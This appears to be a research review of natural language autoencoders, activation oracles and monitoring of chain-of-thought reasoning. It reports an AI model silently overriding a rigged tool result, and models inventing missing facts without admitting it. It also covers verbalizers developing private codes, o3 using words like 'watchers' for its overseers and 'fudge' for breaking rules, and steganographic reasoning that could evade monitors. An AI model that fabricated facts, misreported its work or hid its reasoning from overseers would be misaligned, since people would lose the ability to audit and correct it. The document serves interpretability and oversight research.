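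The researchers compared explanations at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be correct. In practice, they look for recurring themes and don't rely on a detail that appears only once.

Another sign is how much deleting the claim increases the reconstruction error. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, but deleting a false claim related to the text also increased it more than deleting an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld's interpretation is that the reconstructor rewards any wording that brings the vector closer to the original, which would explain both results. True claims help on average because they tend to be closest. Both trends were noisy, so deletion is only a weak test of any one claim.

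Training doesn't seem to remove false claims. Their rate in the Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat while FVE rose. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* describes a small experiment with Qwen3.6-27B in which FVE rose from 0.185 to 0.413, but a judge rated about 90% of the specific claims false even after that rise. That NLA was much less accurate than the Claude ones, so its error rate may not apply to them.

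All these checks concern claims about the text. If an explanation says that Claude suspects a trick, the transcript can't confirm it. Repetition may still be a useful sign for such claims, but researchers haven't shown that it works as well for them. Activations can also contain a persistent error, which would lead to the same false claim at many positions.

### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by rewarding accuracy directly. After training an NLA for Qwen3-8B in the usual way, they trained it for another 50 steps with an additional reward. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each explanation with the text and several possible continuations, and scored it from 1 to 9. The researchers weighted this score so that it accounted for about half the variation in the reward.

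This substantially increased the share of accurate claims. On the researchers' other tests, the NLA clearly got worse only at reporting concepts they had added to the activations. When they rewarded accuracy throughout training, the explanations became vague. For a text announcing a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA trained for accuracy throughout described only an academic event involving the Korean language, probably at a university, which is correct but less informative to an auditor.

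The reward didn't cover claims about the model's inner state, because the judge couldn't check them. Training on it might indirectly make these claims more accurate, if a verbalizer that invents fewer details about the text also attributes fewer invented thoughts to the model. It could equally make explanations seem more trustworthy without improving these claims.

### Better reconstruction, worse auditing

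During the first 100 of 500 training steps, all of Bazzani and Mossing's test scores improved. After that, some declined even though the reconstructions kept improving. One of the tests with declining scores used mathematics problems that Qwen had to answer without writing out any steps. A judge checked whether the explanation just before the answer mentioned a plausible method. Scores for identifying when a book was written also fell.

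The researchers suggest that an explanation has limited room. Theirs were capped at 150 tokens, and a method of calculation may account for only a small part of the activation. If quoting the last few words improves the reconstruction more than describing the method does, training favours the quotation. The explanation could then leave out something important, because a small part of an activation can have a large influence on the model's answer, as the Jacobian lens experiments showed.

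Not every test followed this pattern. Explanations kept getting better at revealing secret words for most of training. Other scores hardly changed after the first 100 steps, including the score for detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. That score may have stayed flat because the activations contain little information about what the model would have answered without the hint. Choosing the version of an NLA with the highest FVE therefore means giving up some kinds of information to get others. An auditor who cares about hidden calculations might prefer an earlier version.

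Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one. This made it better at revealing words and concepts that were easier to read at earlier layers. However, the reconstructor only had to rebuild the activation at one of these layers, so the round trip does not directly check the explanation's claims about the other 27.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle also turns activations into text, but it answers a particular question, such as "Is this statement true?". In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about a million examples with known answers, including questions about hidden instructions and the words before or after an activation. The method has no reconstructor to test whether the activation could be rebuilt from the answer.

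Activation oracles can reveal hidden information. In one test with models that concealed a word, the oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. But a question can suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, the oracle could answer yes because that is plausible. An NLA gets the same prompt for every activation, so an unexpected mention of Russian is stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles whose scores changed by up to ten percentage points when they rephrased a question. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports an AUC of 0.55, barely above chance, for predicting whether a model was about to answer A or B.

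The two methods therefore need different checks. Researchers can test an oracle on questions with known answers, but high average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. An NLA provides a score for every activation, including ones that nobody can label, but the score measures how well the vector is reconstructed, not whether the statements in the text are true.

### What a high FVE establishes

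An FVE of 0.8 means that the reconstructor recovers 80% of the variance in the target model's activations from the explanations. A few hundred words can therefore capture most of the variation in those activations. This doesn't show that the target model uses the recovered information, or that it organises the information in the way the explanations describe.

Some of the recovered variation may reflect the most recent words. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of an explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA whose verbalizer read activations from 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8, and its explanations quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text. The reconstructor begins as a copy of the layers that produced the activation, so a fragment of the original text leads it to produce a similar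 activation. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 is easier to interpret if researchers also report the FVE achieved with a short quotation.

The explanations can identify an activation without supporting accurate conclusions about it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on real conversations using released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a true description and several false versions with one or two claims changed. Scores were scaled so that 0% matched a reader whose evidence had been shuffled between conversations and 100% matched a perfect reader.

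Readers scored 58% to 74% with Qwen's NLA when matching a description to its conversation. Picking the true description from among similar false ones was much harder. On that task, a language model scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the explanations, but 92% to 100% when it read the conversations themselves. Training puts little pressure on the verbalizer to improve, because it never requires the verbalizer to rule out a false description that is close to the truth.

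A low FVE can have several causes. The activation may contain something that is hard to put into words, the verbalizer may have left out information that a probe could read, as in Chalnev's arithmetic test, or the reconstructor may have failed to use information in the explanation.

FVE also doesn't measure whether the target model reads its own codes consistently, because the verbalizer and the reconstructor are additional models trained to work together, and the target model never receives the explanation. To involve the target model, researchers could replace its activation with the unedited reconstruction and run the remaining layers. If its predictions barely changed, the reconstruction would have kept what those layers needed for that text. If they changed a lot despite a high FVE, the missing part of the activation would matter more than its size suggests. Even a perfect result would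 show only that the reconstruction works in place of the original activation, because the later layers would receive the vector and not the words.

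## When the round trip succeeds but the words are false

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can rebuild an activation perfectly from a false description. Suppose a model reads stories about either a king or a merchant, and its activation is $(1,0)$ for a king and $(0,1)$ for a merchant. The verbalizer writes "merchant" for the king and "king" for the merchant. The reconstructor, which was trained with the verbalizer, turns "merchant" into $(1,0)$ and "king" into $(0,1)$. The NLA therefore reconstructs every activation exactly, and the FVE is 1.

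A person who reads "merchant" will wrongly conclude that the story is about a merchant. A reconstructor trained separately on ordinary English would make the same mistake and return $(0,1)$, with a squared error of 2. If kings and merchants are equally common, guessing the mean activation, $(0.5, 0.5)$, gives a squared error of 0.5, so the FVE with this reconstructor is −3.

The swap doesn't change the reconstruction score, just as the round trip gives the same result for all 120 animal codes. Denamganaï proves that this holds for every consistent relabelling of an NLA's explanations, but the proof doesn't show that training produces relabelled NLAs. Better reconstruction might still correlate with truer text in trained NLAs, and experiments are needed to test whether it does.

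### An NLA that starts from falsehoods

Denamganaï cites a 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which reconstruction quality was almost completely independent of whether the descriptions were true. The experimenters used the released training code and changed only the descriptions that Claude writes for the warm start. They trained on 20,000 documents instead of the usual 100,000, and their normal NLA reached an FVE of 0.70.

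Two variants tested whether irrelevant material survives training. In the first, every description ended with a call to destroy Carthage, in the manner of the Roman senator Cato. After the warm start, the verbalizer added this sentence to all its explanations, but it stopped within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the total. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it gave the reconstructor no information and used up part of the 150-token limit.

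In the second variant, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing the structure of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. These references took slightly longer to disappear. After 100 steps, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. Reinforcement learning can remove some of the warm start's quirks, at least those that waste space.

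A false claim that changes with the text is different, because it may help the reconstructor. In the main experiment, the experimenters asked Claude for statements that were related to the text but false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude claimed that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. Claude still almost always quoted the end of the text correctly. For this advertisement, it correctly gave the last word as "wheat" but falsely said the word was part of a digression about Japanese pottery.

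To measure truth, the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and score each claim against its text, with generous partial credit. They call a claim plausible if it is true of the text, since nobody knows which claims are true of the model's computation.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
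| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start nearly caught up with the normal NLA in reconstruction, but 99.3% of its claims remained implausible. The normal NLA got better at reconstruction but lost almost two thirds of its plausible claims. Reinforcement learning made the NLA with the false start slightly more truthful, but this gain was tiny compared with the normal NLA's loss.

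The two NLAs' explanations could look rather similar. One test text was about strength training and broke off partway through the word "exercise". The normal NLA described marketing for rehabilitation equipment, and the other described a book on exercise design. Both got the general subject and the final fragment right but nearly everything else wrong.

These percentages don't apply to all NLAs. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, with 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details supported by the text. But its FVE was 0.61, lower than either Qwen NLA's, so one can't use FVE to predict which of two NLAs is more truthful.

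### How false text can carry information

The experimenters offer two hypotheses. The simpler one is that the reconstruction relies mostly on a few true fragments, above all the quotation of the final token. In earlier tests, deleting an explanation's last paragraph, which is usually about the final token, ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other two paragraphs hardly affected it. In a quick side experiment, an NLA whose warm start used only these last paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. The hypothesis also fits Bazzani and Mossing's finding that the last 12 tokens of a text are enough for an FVE of 0.64. The judge may have given little credit for a correct quotation inside a false sentence, which would explain why the plausibility score was so low.

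The other hypothesis is that the false claims carry information. If Claude tends to invent fishing villages when it reads about weaving, the reconstructor can learn that fishing villages mean weaving. The experimenters compare this with subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. For example, a model told to prefer a certain animal also comes to prefer certain numbers, and a second model trained on these number preferences acquires the preference for the animal. Claude's choice of falsehoods could similarly depend on the text's true content in ways that a reconstructor can learn but a human reader wouldn't notice.

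One could test these hypotheses by swapping the false claims between explanations while leaving each final quotation in place. If the reconstructions became much worse, that would suggest the false claims carried information, whereas little change would suggest the information came mainly from the quotations. Both hypotheses could be partly right, and under either one, an auditor who believed the explanations would be misled.

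### What surviving a paraphrase rules out

Some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs without a warm start produced garbled text while FVE rose, which gave them reason to worry about hidden codes. They tested their finished NLAs by rewording the explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. Rewording should destroy any information hidden in punctuation or the choice between synonyms.

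Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictory claims and cutting the explanation to two or three sentences each lowered it much more, but both changes delete information, so the larger drop is not clear evidence of a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still think enough further training would probably lead to hidden messages, although they haven't seen this happen.

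Dingeto ran similar tests on a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt activations. The scores are scaled so that mismatched pairs would get 0 and a perfect reconstruction would get 1.

| Change to the explanation | Score | Share of original score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
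| Mask words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 | 85% |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask the content words | 0.04 | 4% |

The reconstructor evidently relies on the meaning of the content words, not their exact form. This is evidence against a code hidden in style, but not against a false description. In the opening example, a paraphrase might turn "merchant" into "trader", and a French translation would use "marchand". The reconstructor started as an ordinary language model, for which these words are closely related, so it may well turn all three into the activation for a king, and in that case none of the tests in the table would detect the swap.

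The same limitation applies to putting a paraphraser between the verbalizer and the reconstructor during training. This would discourage codes that depend on exact wording, such as an odd adjective, but it would do little to discourage false statements, because any competent paraphraser would preserve them.

### Flipping one claim at a time

To find out which statements a reconstruction depends on, Dingeto changes a single claim $c$ to a false or different alternative and leaves the rest of the explanation alone. If $\tilde r$ is the scaled reconstruction score, the effect of the change is

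$$\Delta \tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

where $z$ is the original explanation and $z_{\neg c}$ the edited one. The claim is grounded if the score falls by more than a threshold, such as 0.05. Grounding in this sense is about the reconstructor and doesn't show that the target model uses the information. It also doesn't show that the claim is true, which one has to check separately.

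| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The reconstruction depends on correct information | The reconstruction depends on false wording, possibly a private code |
| Not grounded | The claim is correct but adds little, or is a lucky guess | The claim is an error that the reconstructor ignores |

To know exactly what is true, Dingeto trained small transformers on 120,000 artificial stories. Each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, chosen from short lists. The activation comes from after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so it can't contain those last two, which the story generator picks at random.

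In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and she later juggles and finds a bead. The table shows the words that two verbalizers used, the first from a normally trained model and the second from a model trained with Dingeto's proposed remedy, described below. Each number is the drop in score when the word is flipped.

| Detail | Truth | Normal model | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia (0.01) | Mia (0.33) |
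| Place | forest | market (0.10) | forest (0.32) |
| Object | compass | mirror (0.11) | compass (0.33) |
| Activity | juggle | paint (0.14) | juggle (0.00) |
| Ending | bead | shell (0.00) | acorn (0.00) |

The normal explanation had a reconstruction score of 0.94, but the reconstruction depended on the false words "market", "mirror" and "paint" and hardly at all on the one true word. With the remedy, the reconstruction depended on all three details the activation could contain. The word "juggle" was correct only by chance, and the reconstruction rightly did not depend on it.

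Such grounded but false wording appeared in all five runs with standard training, across two kinds of artificial text. For the affected details, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 0.30 to 0.80. The verbalizers had been trained only to help their reconstructors. They were not rewarded for secrecy and were given no information to conceal.

A false word can be grounded without carrying information about the activation. If a verbalizer wrote "paint" for every story, its reconstructor might do worse with any other word simply because it was never trained on another word in that position. To show that "paint" carries information, one would have to check that the verbalizer writes it for some activations and not others.

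### Replacing the reconstructor

If false wording helps reconstruction only because the NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor have adapted to each other, it should not help a reconstructor that has never seen this verbalizer's output. Dingeto trained such a reconstructor and repeated the flips. For details with suspected codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims that had been grounded stayed grounded.

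The overall reconstruction scores fell by 0.17 to 0.38. A worse reconstructor could explain this drop, but then the true claims should have lost their grounding too. Dingeto also trained an independent reconstructor on different sentence templates, in case the first one had learned a convention from shared phrasing. The results were within about 0.05 of the earlier ones.

Denamganaï tried a related swap, using Gemma's reconstructor on Qwen's explanations and vice versa, in the test of distinguishing a conversation's true description from similar false ones. Qwen's explanations scored no worse with Gemma's reconstructor than with Qwen's own. Gemma's explanations scored better with Gemma's own reconstructor when the true description was in its original wording, which suggests that the two parts of Gemma's NLA had developed some private conventions. But both NLAs did poorly even with their own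 reconstructors, so private conventions can't be the main reason for their low scores.

### Unsupported details in a released NLA

Dingeto flipped 1,517 specific claims in the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA's explanations on ordinary web text. Only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. The average reconstruction score was 0.84.

Such a test is meaningful only if the editing is precise. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor changed exactly one claim only 68.4% of the time. It often rewrote surrounding text too, and these extra changes made claims look grounded about seven times as often. The published figures come from an editor that got 99.3% of its edits right.

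Even so, Dingeto treats 2% as a lower bound, because the reconstruction score isn't very sensitive to individual facts. In a control test with a topic that the activation was known to encode, the score detected the topic only 28% of the time. If the score missed flipped claims equally often, the true share would be between 7% and 8%, but this is only an illustration because the two tests differ so much. Repetition could also hide grounding. When an explanation mentions a rabbit six times, changing one mention may barely change the score even if the reconstructor depends on the rabbit.

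Dingeto considers the contrast between general meaning and specific facts more reliable than the 2% figure. After correction for chance, linear probes recovered specific facts from a single activation about 6% of the time and the general meaning about 18% of the time. The activation may still determine the missing facts in principle, as the injectivity results suggest, but not in a form these probes could read.

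The released NLA thus seems to have a different problem from the artificial one. False words influenced the reconstruction in the stories, but most of the specific claims on web text hardly influence it, so nothing in training corrects them when they are wrong. When the verbalizer was rewarded for grounded claims, it learned to merge and repackage its sentences in ways that raised the reward, but the share of grounded claims in the independent test stayed about the same. Sampling five explanations and having a judge pick the most truthful one reduced the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

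### Training the model to stay readable

The remedy, called RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), changes the target model instead of the NLA. Researchers choose some content that they want to be able to read, such as whether each of 64 words occurred recently. They attach small linear predictors to a layer and train the model and the predictors together to minimise

$$L_{\text{language}} + w\, L_{\text{predictors}}$$

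The first term is the usual error in predicting text, and the second is the error in predicting the chosen content from the activations. The weight $w$ sets how much readability matters. Because the predictors learn from facts about the text, they don't depend on what any verbalizer writes. To check the result, Dingeto discards the predictors and trains new probes.

In the artificial stories, the new probes identified the chosen details perfectly. New verbalizers stated those details correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared in any of the five runs. The model's prediction error rose by only 0.001 nats (a nat is a unit of information slightly larger than a bit).

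Dingeto then applied the method to Pythia-160M, a small language model. With 64 chosen words, new probes had an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in the ordinary model. Prediction error rose by 0.010 nats, or about 1% less probability on the correct next token, which was too small to distinguish from no change. With 512 words, prediction error rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or 13% to 18% less probability.

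The first attempt with 512 words also failed. Most of the words are absent from any short passage, so the predictors got a low error by always predicting "absent", and new probes could read no more than before. The predictors' training error would not have revealed this failure. Giving more weight to the rare cases where a word was present fixed it.

The verbalizer benefited less than the probes did. In Pythia, 44% of the words it claimed to find in the text were there, compared with 6% without the remedy. But the share of grounded words still exceeded the share of true ones by 33 percentage points, down from 42. A larger reconstructor and a direct reward for truth didn't close the remaining gap between verbalizer and probe. Dingeto therefore recommends using the probe to check the verbalizer's claims.

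This check also works when someone chooses false claims that keep the reconstruction score high. Replacing a true word with a random absent one lowered the score by 0.173 on average, but the most favourable replacement lowered it by only 0.022. The probe still separated these high-scoring false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.508, about chance, in the ordinary model.

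These results apply only to content that researchers choose in advance. The probe read words ranked just outside the chosen 64 no better than it did in the ordinary model, so the method offers no protection against an unexpected plan or motive. The method also requires training the target model, and the readability fades once the additional objective is removed, although applying the objective at every tenth step kept most of the readability. Changing the chosen content in the activation barely affected the model's behaviour, so reading that content correctly wouldn't explain what the model does.

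### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that even an NLA with no private code would leave the most important claims untested. They call an explanation sufficient if it contains enough information to recover the activation, and faithful if the role it assigns to the activation is the one the activation plays in producing the output.

The explanation in their example has two parts. The first identifies the activation by the words it responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". The second describes its function as deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor, someone could delete the second, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without changing the score.

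In practice, the second part would usually shift the reconstruction a little, but the score would not depend on whether that part was true. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a police line-up, in which a witness who doesn't know what a suspect did on the night in question can still describe him well enough for the police to pick him out.

A good reconstruction score isn't enough to justify a claim about an activation's role, but that doesn't mean such claims are usually false. The two parts are also less distinct than the example suggests, because a mention of softening bad news helps to identify the kind of text. A true characterisation may therefore often reconstruct well, but we can't tell from the score alone when this has happened.

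Šekrst and Geld are particularly concerned about how people outside the field will read NLA explanations. Anthropic introduced the method as one that "does speak for itself—literally", a bolder claim than any in the technical paper. A regulator who believed this might treat an explanation as testimony, or the lack of an incriminating one as proof of innocence.

### Independent evidence for particular readings

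Researchers don't have to rely on the reconstruction score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use explanations to form hypotheses, then test them by other means. For example, they edited the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and they found the faulty training data behind the Russian answers. In the Russian case, they also replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the prompt, and Claude still answered in Russian. This supported the NLA explanation that Claude had settled on the language before it reached that word.

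In another case, the researchers rigged Claude's code tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand and was using that instead of the tool's result. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The graphs showed features for numbers ending in 91 before the tool ran, and these features influenced the final answer more than the tool's 492 did.

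Bazzani and Mossing provide a different kind of support, using a test whose answers were partly known. They gave Qwen3-8B 62 office tasks that it couldn't complete because necessary information was missing, and kept the cases in which it invented the information without admitting it. Some explanations of the activations at the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". In transcripts without invention, a judge found signs of fabrication in only about 1% of explanations. The results varied a lot between NLAs trained in the same way, but they suggest that explanations can reveal something about the model's situation that isn't evident from its answer.

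Evidence of this kind supports only the claim it tests. In the calculation, the explanations also mentioned deception at the point where Claude gave its answer. Since they hadn't mentioned it earlier, the researchers took this to mean that Claude had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The attribution graphs confirmed where the 491 came from, but not whether "deception" was the right word.

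Šekrst and Geld object that independent confirmation is hardest to get where auditors need it most. Researchers know the right answer when they have planted a hidden goal in a test model, but not when they suspect a real model of strategic deception. In the second case, an explanation may remain an untested hypothesis indefinitely.

Šekrst and Geld suggest making tests like the rhyme experiment routine for claims about an activation's role. If editing a claim hardly changed the rebuilt vector, researchers would mark the claim as unverified. If the vector did change, they would steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changed as expected if the claim were true. Šekrst and Geld would also report claims about roles separately from those that only identify the activation. They would publish the error rate for claims that can be checked as a minimum estimate of the error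 rate for the rest.

A failed test wouldn't refute a claim, since even the "rabbit" edit worked only about half the time. The procedure also can't detect what an explanation leaves out. Denamganaï gave Qwen and Gemma multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then repeated the questions without the hint to find out whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether it had. The NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, so researchers had no claim about it to edit and test.

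## Whether written reasoning turns into a private code

A natural language autoencoder can settle on false wording because training scores only the reconstruction. Similarly, a language model could give ordinary words private meanings in its chain of thought, because it reads its own text back and training often scores only the final answer. Its answers could then stay correct while people misunderstood its reasoning.

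### A message from a model to its own later steps

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps, called its opaque serial depth. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a version that can be calculated before training, and finds that in open-weight models it mostly rises with the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Models therefore still have to use the text for long calculations, but they don't have to write it in English.

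The text works like a message from the model to its own later steps. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the probability that a model gives the answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\, \pi(y \mid x, z)$$

where $z$ runs over all the reasoning texts the model could write. The first factor is the probability of writing a text, and the second is the probability of giving the answer after reading it. As with the relabelled animals, a model could swap "half" and "double" both when it writes and when it reads, so that it writes "double 6" and still continues with 3. The sum stays the same, so training that rewards only correct answers wouldn't undo the swap. Sullivan and Koller prove that such training sets no limit on how far a model's language can drift from human language, whereas training on a fixed set of example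 texts does.

A model that starts from ordinary English can't easily reach the swapped code, though. If training changed how the model used "double" in writing before changing how it read the word, answers would get worse and the reward would push the model back toward the ordinary usage. The meaning of an occasional piece of jargon could shift more easily because few answers depend on it.

A model can calculate in a private code only if each sign means the same thing whenever the model reads it. The model can define a sign within a chain of thought, as in "let w be the width". If the text doesn't define a convention, the model has to store it in its weights. The weights are the same for every question, so the convention should recur across many samples, although a sign's meaning may depend on the context.

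The code also needs enough capacity. A token chosen freely from the whole vocabulary can carry many bits, but a choice between two synonyms carries at most one, so a code that has to pass as ordinary prose can carry much less information. The model must also be able to compute with the information it reads back, not just store it.

For a private code to develop, training must also favour it, or at least not oppose it. Rewarding only correct answers doesn't constrain how the reasoning is worded. Adding a penalty on length favours shorter wording, whether or not a person can follow it.

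### Four kinds of reasoning that a reader can get wrong

People use "hidden reasoning" to mean several different things. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes the first three in the table. The last covers models that don't reason in words at all.

| Kind | What the reader sees | Why the reader goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
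| Unfaithful reasoning | A clear argument for the answer | The answer came from something else, such as a hint in the prompt |
| Shorthand | Clipped or strange text | The reader can't fill in what the model left out |
| Disguised reasoning | Clear text about another subject | The text conceals the real working |
| Wordless reasoning | Vectors or invented tokens | The signs have no ordinary meaning |

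Only disguised reasoning and wordless reasoning require a private code. Unfaithful reasoning can be in ordinary English, and a more patient or more knowledgeable reader may be able to follow shorthand. Familiar words with new meanings are harder to classify, because the text looks clear, as it does in disguised reasoning, but the model needn't be hiding anything.

Even clear text can be a poor guide to what produced an answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much individual reasoning steps mattered to the answer and tested whether one could tell this from their text. Judging a step's importance from its text worked reasonably well when the answer was wrong, but hardly at all when the answer was right.

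Schulz and colleagues write that nobody has yet observed disguised reasoning in a production model. They found that models learn to send a hidden message more easily than they learn to disguise their reasoning. Disguised reasoning didn't make frontier models' answers more accurate than having no written reasoning, except on one task that made hiding unusually easy.

### The vocabulary of o3

The best-documented case of odd vocabulary comes from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues found that certain words were far more common in its reasoning than in ordinary web text. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, some of these words had fairly stable meanings. "Watchers" often stood for human overseers, and "fudge" and "cunning" seemed to go with breaking rules. The meanings of "illusions" and "overshadow" shifted, and the words often appeared in cryptic phrases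 such as "disclaim illusions".

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI traced some of this vocabulary through a stage of o3's training before any safety training. The model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" at first, but used them more often as training went on. More of these uses also came to refer to whatever might be monitoring or grading the model, rather than to something in the task. A person who read "scoreboard" in its ordinary sense could miss that the model was reasoning about its own reward.

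The researchers had to review many texts by hand to notice these shifts. Phrases like "disclaim illusions" are easy to spot because they make no sense, but "scoreboard" fits naturally into a sentence about a game. The model also used "Redwood", part of the name of an AI safety organisation, more often than "OpenAI", and used it loosely to refer to deception, evaluation or alignment.

These findings show that familiar words can acquire new meanings during training, but not that o3 used the words to carry out a calculation or needed the new meanings to get answers right. A reader who knows what "watchers" refers to can still translate it into plain English.

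The strange phrases and the shifts in meaning may have different causes. In a discussion of *The Unintelligibility is Ours* (2026), an essay on odd language in chains of thought, a researcher who co-wrote the o3 study said that strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" seem to come mostly from the later safety training. Before that training, the texts contained far less such repetition, but word meanings were already shifting.

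### A measurement that a faulty server may have spoiled

The most cited measurements of illegible reasoning come from Jose's *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* (2025). Jose gave models graduate-level science questions without the multiple-choice options and had GPT-4o score how hard their reasoning was to read. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, had an average illegibility score of 4.3, and some of its reasoning was complete gibberish.

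*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026) repeated the R1 test with the same code but a different company running the model. The average score fell to 2.3, and no text scored above 5. Accuracy also rose, from 36.6% to 40.5%. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, the share of incorrect answers fell from 78% to 48%. Both companies apparently ran the model at the same numerical precision, so the original company had probably set it up badly in some other way.

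Jose replied that this was convincing evidence of contamination and that some of the paper's claims therefore lacked good support. Anyone measuring illegibility should first check that the model performs as well as expected. Otherwise, they could mistake gibberish from a faulty server for a language the model learned in training.

It is less clear whether the gibberish helped R1 and the other models answer. Sullivan and Koller cite Jose's finding that removing the illegible parts made answers considerably less accurate. Jose still considers this result interesting, and points out that illegible text could be better than no text but worse than readable text. For R1, the repeated test supports the idea that illegible text is worse than readable text, but it didn't test what happens when the gibberish is removed. In another of Jose's experiments, with 100 chains of thought for each of 100 questions,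 legibility barely correlated with correctness overall.

### Training with and without example solutions

Sullivan and Koller looked for drift in a controlled setting. They trained three small base models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics problems. Some runs used human-annotated solutions, and others used only a reward for correct answers. They then gave parts of the resulting chains of thought to other models, without the question, and asked them to guess the original model's answer.

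For Llama and Gemma, the reward-trained models' reasoning was harder to follow than the example-trained reasoning. On a summary score where negative values mean less readable, Llama scored −0.24 and Gemma −0.17. Qwen scored 0.02, which is almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its first answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour to earn its reward.

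They also found that separate reward-trained runs of Llama and Gemma read each other's reasoning less well than separate example-trained runs did, and they infer that each reward-trained run drifted in its own direction. However, the example-trained runs were all trained on the same solutions, so one would expect them to read each other's reasoning well. A better test for a private code would be whether each run reads its own reasoning better than the other runs read it.

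Some of the apparent drift may also be poor reasoning. The best reward-trained Llama models solved only 23% of the problems, and the Gemma models 12%. In one example, a model confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. The researchers interpret this as a change in what the words refer to, but it could be an ordinary mistake.

Their most worrying theorem is that limiting drift also limits the reward a model can reach. They take this to suggest that reasoning can't become easier to monitor without a loss of performance. But they measure drift by how improbable human text becomes under the model, so it increases when a model stops making human mistakes. Suppose 40% of human solutions contain a certain mistake, and a model writes exactly as people do except that it makes this mistake only 1% of the time. Its drift is

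$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.99} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.01} \approx 1.2$$

If the model makes the mistake only 0.01% of the time, its drift rises to 3.0, and the drift grows without limit as the mistake rate approaches zero. Yet every sentence this model writes could have been written by a person. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that better reasoning has to be less readable.

Sullivan and Koller cite the developers of DeepSeek-R1, who found that a predecessor, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Penalising the mixing made the text more readable but lowered performance. The mixing wasn't necessarily a new code, since bilingual people also switch languages in the middle of a thought.

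### Dense reasoning and weaker readers

A model's reasoning can also become harder to follow because the model writes down less. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning text from four frontier models and found that GPT-6 Astra's was the shortest and the hardest to compress with a standard program. To check a division, Astra wrote only "verify420261 /1014161 yes", while Claude Opus 4.8 split the matching multiplication into two parts and added the results.

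When Luo and colleagues gave Astra's reasoning to other models, strong models used it with little loss. Weaker ones used it less well and sometimes failed to give an answer that the text already stated. This fits shorthand better than a private code, which a strong model from another company shouldn't have understood so well.

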